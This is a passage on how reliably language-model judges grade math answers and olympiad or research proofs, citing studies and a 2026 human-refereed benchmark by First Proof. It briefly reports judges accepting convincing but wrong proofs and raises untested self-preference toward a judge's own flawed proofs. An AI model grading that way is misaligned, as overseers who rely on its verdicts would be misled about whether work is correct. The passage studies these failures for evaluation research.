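A useless judge can have high raw accuracy on MATH500 by accepting every answer, and on olympiad proofs by rejecting every proof, since valid ones are scarce. A program that rejected all 429 proofs that GPT-OSS-120B graded would be right on 78% of them.

The tendency to accept convincing but wrong work also reappears, both in GPT-5 and in the newer judges tested on *AdvancedMathBench*.

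Giving a judge a reference helps less reliably with proofs than with short answers. When Mahdavi and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B the correct answers to the 19 short-answer problems, the share of accepted solutions that were right rose from 60% to 92%. A marking scheme for proofs raised the corresponding share from 39% to 61% on one set, but only from 23% to 24% on another. A judge can match a short answer to the reference, but a valid proof may use a different method from the reference.

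These studies leave other findings untested. None of them has weak and strong models prove the same theorems, so they can't show whether flawed proofs get harder to catch as the model writing them improves. They also don't compare a judge's verdicts on theorems it can and can't prove, or measure self-preference by replacing the judge's own flawed proof with another model's.

Such tests need reliable human verdicts on proofs, and these are expensive. First Proof (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems on research mathematics, still used about 30 expert referees in its October 2026 round. They graded five systems' solutions to ten problems whose human proofs were unpublished. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), the refereeing was double blind, and referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution of earlier work separately.

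The separate scores matter because a correct proof can still be poorly written. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, but the referees found adequate citations in only four of its solutions. ProofCouncil, which combines Astra with other models, solved nine. Part of its lead may come from models checking one another's work, although it also cost about fifty times as much to run.

First Proof has published the solutions and the referees' reports, so researchers could run current judges on the same proofs and compare their verdicts with the referees'. There are fewer than 50 solutions, and many are correct, so the comparison would give only a rough estimate of how often a judge misses an error.
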